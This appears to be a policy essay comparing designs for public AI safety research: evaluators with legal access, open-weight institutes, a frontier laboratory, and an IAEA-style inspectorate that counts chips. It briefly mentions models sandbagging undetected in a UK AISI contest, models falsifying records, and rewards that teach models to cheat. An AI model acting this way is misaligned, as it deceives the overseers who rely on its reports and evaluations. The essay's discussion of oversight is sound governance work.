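Switzerland has shown that public institutions can train a large model. Two federal universities (EPFL and ETH Zurich) and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained it on about 15 trillion tokens of public text in more than 1,000 languages, using up to 4,096 of Nvidia's GH200 chips. They published the weights, training data and checkpoints, so outsiders can study how the model developed.

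Apertus's developers reported that it performed nearly as well as the best models whose training data is fully public. It was far behind the leading closed models of the time, such as GPT-5. Apertus is good evidence that a public team can manage a training run costing about $9 million, but not that such a team could manage one costing $700 million.

Most public programmes lend computing power to other people's projects instead of running a laboratory. EuroHPC, the European Union's joint supercomputing programme, had about 32,000 AI chips across eight machines in 2024, most of them from an older generation, according to Juijn and colleagues. Its AI Factories programme then offered computing to start-ups and researchers. In early 2025, spending was capped at €400 million per site, enough for about 5,000 superchips. That February, the European Commission announced a plan for larger "gigafactories"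 with around 100,000 AI chips each. In the United States, the National Science Foundation opened a pilot of a National AI Research Resource in 2024 to give researchers computing time and data.

*The European Commission is playing with words*, an opinion piece in Science|Business, accuses the Commission of using the language of CERN for programmes that fall far short of it, and calls on a coalition of willing countries to found a real research centre. The criticism is partly fair, because shared computers don't give anyone a common research agenda or a permanent team. But they can supply computing power, which is one of the things a public institute most needs.

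### Would it join the race or trail behind?

A well-funded public laboratory might add another competitor to a race that already worries safety researchers. Sentinel's rule against pushing capabilities ahead of safety directly addresses this risk, though its director would have to decide what counted as a safety improvement. Juijn and colleagues respond that the institution they propose would explore different methods from the companies.

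Their colleagues' later plans weaken that answer. Petropoulos and colleagues want the institution to improve Europe's competitiveness from the start and to be capable of one day advancing the world's most powerful AI systems. Reddel and Pataki argue in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* that the institution would serve society instead of shareholders, but they also suggest paying its members dividends from commercial models. Governments that expected dividends would have some of the same reasons to hurry as a company's investors.

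*We can prevent AI disaster like we prevented nuclear* proposes a more radical solution, in which a single international laboratory, the Multilateral AGI Consortium (MAGIC), would do all the high-risk research on artificial general intelligence and governments would make such research illegal everywhere else. This would end the race if every important country enforced the ban, but mostly because of the ban rather than the laboratory. Countries able to agree on the ban would already have solved the hardest political problem.

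The opposite worry is that a public laboratory would never catch up. Juijn and colleagues sized their proposed laboratory for the competition they expected in 2026, and that year is nearly over. Petropoulos and colleagues estimate that AI chips last four years on average, so governments would have to replace most of the hardware soon after the first three-year budget ran out. They respond that the Chinese company DeepSeek did well with relatively few resources, and that a new method can matter more than the largest budget.

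How much it matters that a government laboratory trails the leading companies depends on the laboratory's purpose. Juijn and colleagues argue that a small effort would be wasted because customers choose the best model. That is a good argument about selling products, but research can be valuable without the best model. As with research on open-weight models, a delay would matter mainly for warnings about new dangers. A laboratory that accepted some delay could be much smaller than the one they propose.

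### Pay, procurement and self-evaluation

EuroHPC shows how public rules can slow a technical organisation. Petropoulos and colleagues cite the European Court of Auditors' finding that it recruited only 21 additional people, for a total of 36. EuroHPC blamed a shortage of administrative staff and difficulty finding rare specialists. Petropoulos and colleagues respond that it had also chosen restrictive hiring conditions that its legal form, a Joint Undertaking, did not require. They recommend the same legal form for the institution they propose, with freer rules on pay, because it let EuroHPC start work ten months after the Commission proposed it.

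Reddel and Pataki acknowledge that Europe chronically delivers infrastructure late, and want experienced managers from industry to build the computing clusters. They also point out that well-known researchers, such as Geoffrey Irving at UK AISI and Paul Christiano at its American counterpart, can attract others. UK AISI's success in hiring supports this, but the laboratory they propose would need 3,000 people, many times UK AISI's technical staff. With an average cost of €500,000 per person, the laboratory might recruit many of them from universities and non-profit evaluators, which pay less than companies do. That could weaken public oversight of the companies while the laboratory grows.

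A public laboratory would also have to decide whether its own models were safe. Under Petropoulos and colleagues' plan, one of the two expert boards would help write the safety rules and then audit whether the laboratory followed them. Its members wouldn't work for the director, but they would be auditing compliance with rules they had helped write. An outside evaluator with a legal right to publish would be a better check.

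Public ownership would make such a check easier to arrange. The founding governments could require in the laboratory's charter that evaluators get full access, including to checkpoints, training data and incident records. Evaluators would then have one developer near the frontier that couldn't refuse them, and they could learn which kinds of access are most useful.

### Would grants do more?

The Centre for Future Generations' plan would cost an average of €10.5 billion a year over three years, well over 100 times UK AISI's planned annual budget. The total could endow more than 100 institutions like Wallsten's. A single laboratory seems unlikely to be the best use of that much money if the aim is to produce as much safety research as possible.

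Grants have limits too. The field has so few specialists that a programme of that size would run out of qualified applicants long before it ran out of money. Small grants also can't be combined into one large training run. Juijn and colleagues cite a European language-model project with less than €100 million to divide among 16 countries, which they consider far too little to produce a competitive general-purpose model. Grants therefore suit the many experiments that need only a few chips and a good idea, as the discovery of emergent misalignment did.

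### The case for an "IAEA for AI"

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets nuclear safety standards, inspects sites and helps countries in emergencies. National governments enforce the standards. Altman and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, have both proposed a similar agency for AI, as Afina and Lewis (2023) note in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*.

Supporters of an enforcement agency argue that AI safety suffers more from a lack of enforcement than from a lack of research. Companies have already described dangers that should make them stop, but Anthropic was able to drop its promise to pause. In the supporters' view, a new research centre would produce more findings that companies could ignore, whereas an agency that could discover violations and trigger penalties would give companies a reason to act.

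The supporters would begin with an international agreement on a few red lines, such as a level of capability that no developer may exceed without proven safeguards. Each country would want proof that its rivals were complying, so an inspectorate would follow. Experts could settle the technical details later, as they did for the ozone layer, where countries signed a general convention in 1985 and agreed specific limits in 1987. The IAEA, however, opened in 1957, 11 years before countries signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so governments could also start an inspectorate before they agree on red lines.

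Computer chips are the easiest thing to inspect. Brundage's *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* describes a version of the agency that would have access to parts of the chip supply chain, so it could locate and inspect the largest data centres. The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* summarises a proposal by Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge to let only countries that make verifiable commitments to safe computing import large numbers of chips.

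Afina and Lewis object that nuclear technology and AI are very different, and Wallsten describes several of the differences. Thousands of companies develop AI, their models' abilities are hard to observe, and the same model can help design a medicine or a poison. AI has no equivalent of the enrichment level that separates reactor fuel from material for a bomb. Chips are easier to smuggle than reactors, and Wallsten cites a $160 million smuggling network that came to light in December 2025.

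Counting chips could also miss dangerous models as developers learn to train capable models with less compute. By Epoch AI's estimates, an inspector looking for training runs above the Illinois threshold of 10²⁶ operations would have found Grok 4 but missed the similarly capable Kimi K2.5. The threshold would need frequent revision, and a lower one would cover many more developers.

Because of these objections, inspection would be incomplete, as nuclear inspection has always been. Wallsten cites an analysis in which Mauricio Baker argues that, with enough preparation, verifying agreements on AI hardware and large training runs might be no harder than nuclear arms control. Brundage uses the example of Iran to argue that even a real inspectorate isn't enough to prevent an international crisis. An AI agency would also need governments willing to respond to its findings.

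Inspection and research depend on each other more than this debate suggests. Inspectors could start counting chips with little new science, but they couldn't yet enforce a red line on hidden abilities. Today's methods for detecting such abilities mostly failed in UK AISI's sandbagging contest. For this kind of reason, the Tony Blair Institute wanted Sentinel to become the "brain" of an international regulator, and Belfield proposes a CERN for AI alongside his inspectorate. Inspectors could also help researchers by requiring companies to share records of failures that they now keep to themselves.

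The two functions would fit badly together in an organisation that also trained frontier models. Companies could reasonably refuse to open their systems to a competitor, and the inspectorate would have to inspect its own laboratory. An institute that worked mainly on open-weight models would face much less of this conflict.

### Three designs compared

Governments could expand an existing evaluator and give it a legal right of access, build a public institute that does research on open-weight models, or build a laboratory that trains near the frontier. The table compares these options on the five marks of research capacity. The costs of the first two are illustrative and assume $300,000 a year per person, plus 5,000 chips at $2 an hour for the institute. The laboratory's figures come from the Centre for Future Generations.

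| | Evaluator with guaranteed access | Institute using open-weight models | Laboratory near the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own agenda | Chooses its questions, but about models that companies have built | Chooses any question that open models can answer | Chooses freely, unless governments want products |
| Ability to train or modify models | Only if the law includes fine-tuning | Fine-tunes large models and trains medium-sized ones | Trains models of any size |
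| Its own compute | Little | About 5,000 chips | About 400,000 chips |
| Specialist staff | About 100 | About 200 | About 3,000 |
| Funding that no laboratory can withdraw | Yes, if a levy or public grant pays for it | Yes, though ministers could cut it | Yes, but a large target for cuts |
| Cost per year | About $30 million | About $150 million | About €10.5 billion |

The evaluator would be enough to answer questions about a particular company. With a right to inspect checkpoints and logs and talk to staff, it could check whether a safety claim was true, find out when a model began to falsify records, and reconstruct an accident without negotiating for transcripts. It couldn't easily find out what would have happened if the company had trained the model differently. Neither of the other designs could replace it, because even a laboratory with 400,000 chips couldn't find out what OpenAI's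 agents had done by studying its own models.

The institute could investigate most questions about how models in general behave, such as which rewards teach them to cheat. It could train a model as large as Apertus in about five weeks if each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. It could also train many much smaller models. It would miss abilities that appear only in the newest closed models, and it would depend partly on companies that publish weights. UK AISI could become this kind of institute for little more than the £100 million (roughly $130 million) a year it may soon have.

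Only a laboratory near the frontier could test whether a new design or a different choice of training data still made models safer at the largest scale. Companies have the equipment to do this but little reason to try designs that might produce a weaker product. This is the best argument for a public laboratory, and it would be much stronger if a promising design already worked in medium-sized models.

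So it makes sense to fund the evaluator and the institute first. Together they would cost about $180 million a year on these assumptions, and each could answer questions that the other couldn't. If the institute then found a method that needed a test at full scale, governments could pay for a single training run on rented chips. Even at $700 million for the final run, plus preparation, that would be far cheaper than a permanent laboratory, and it would show whether a public team could do the work.
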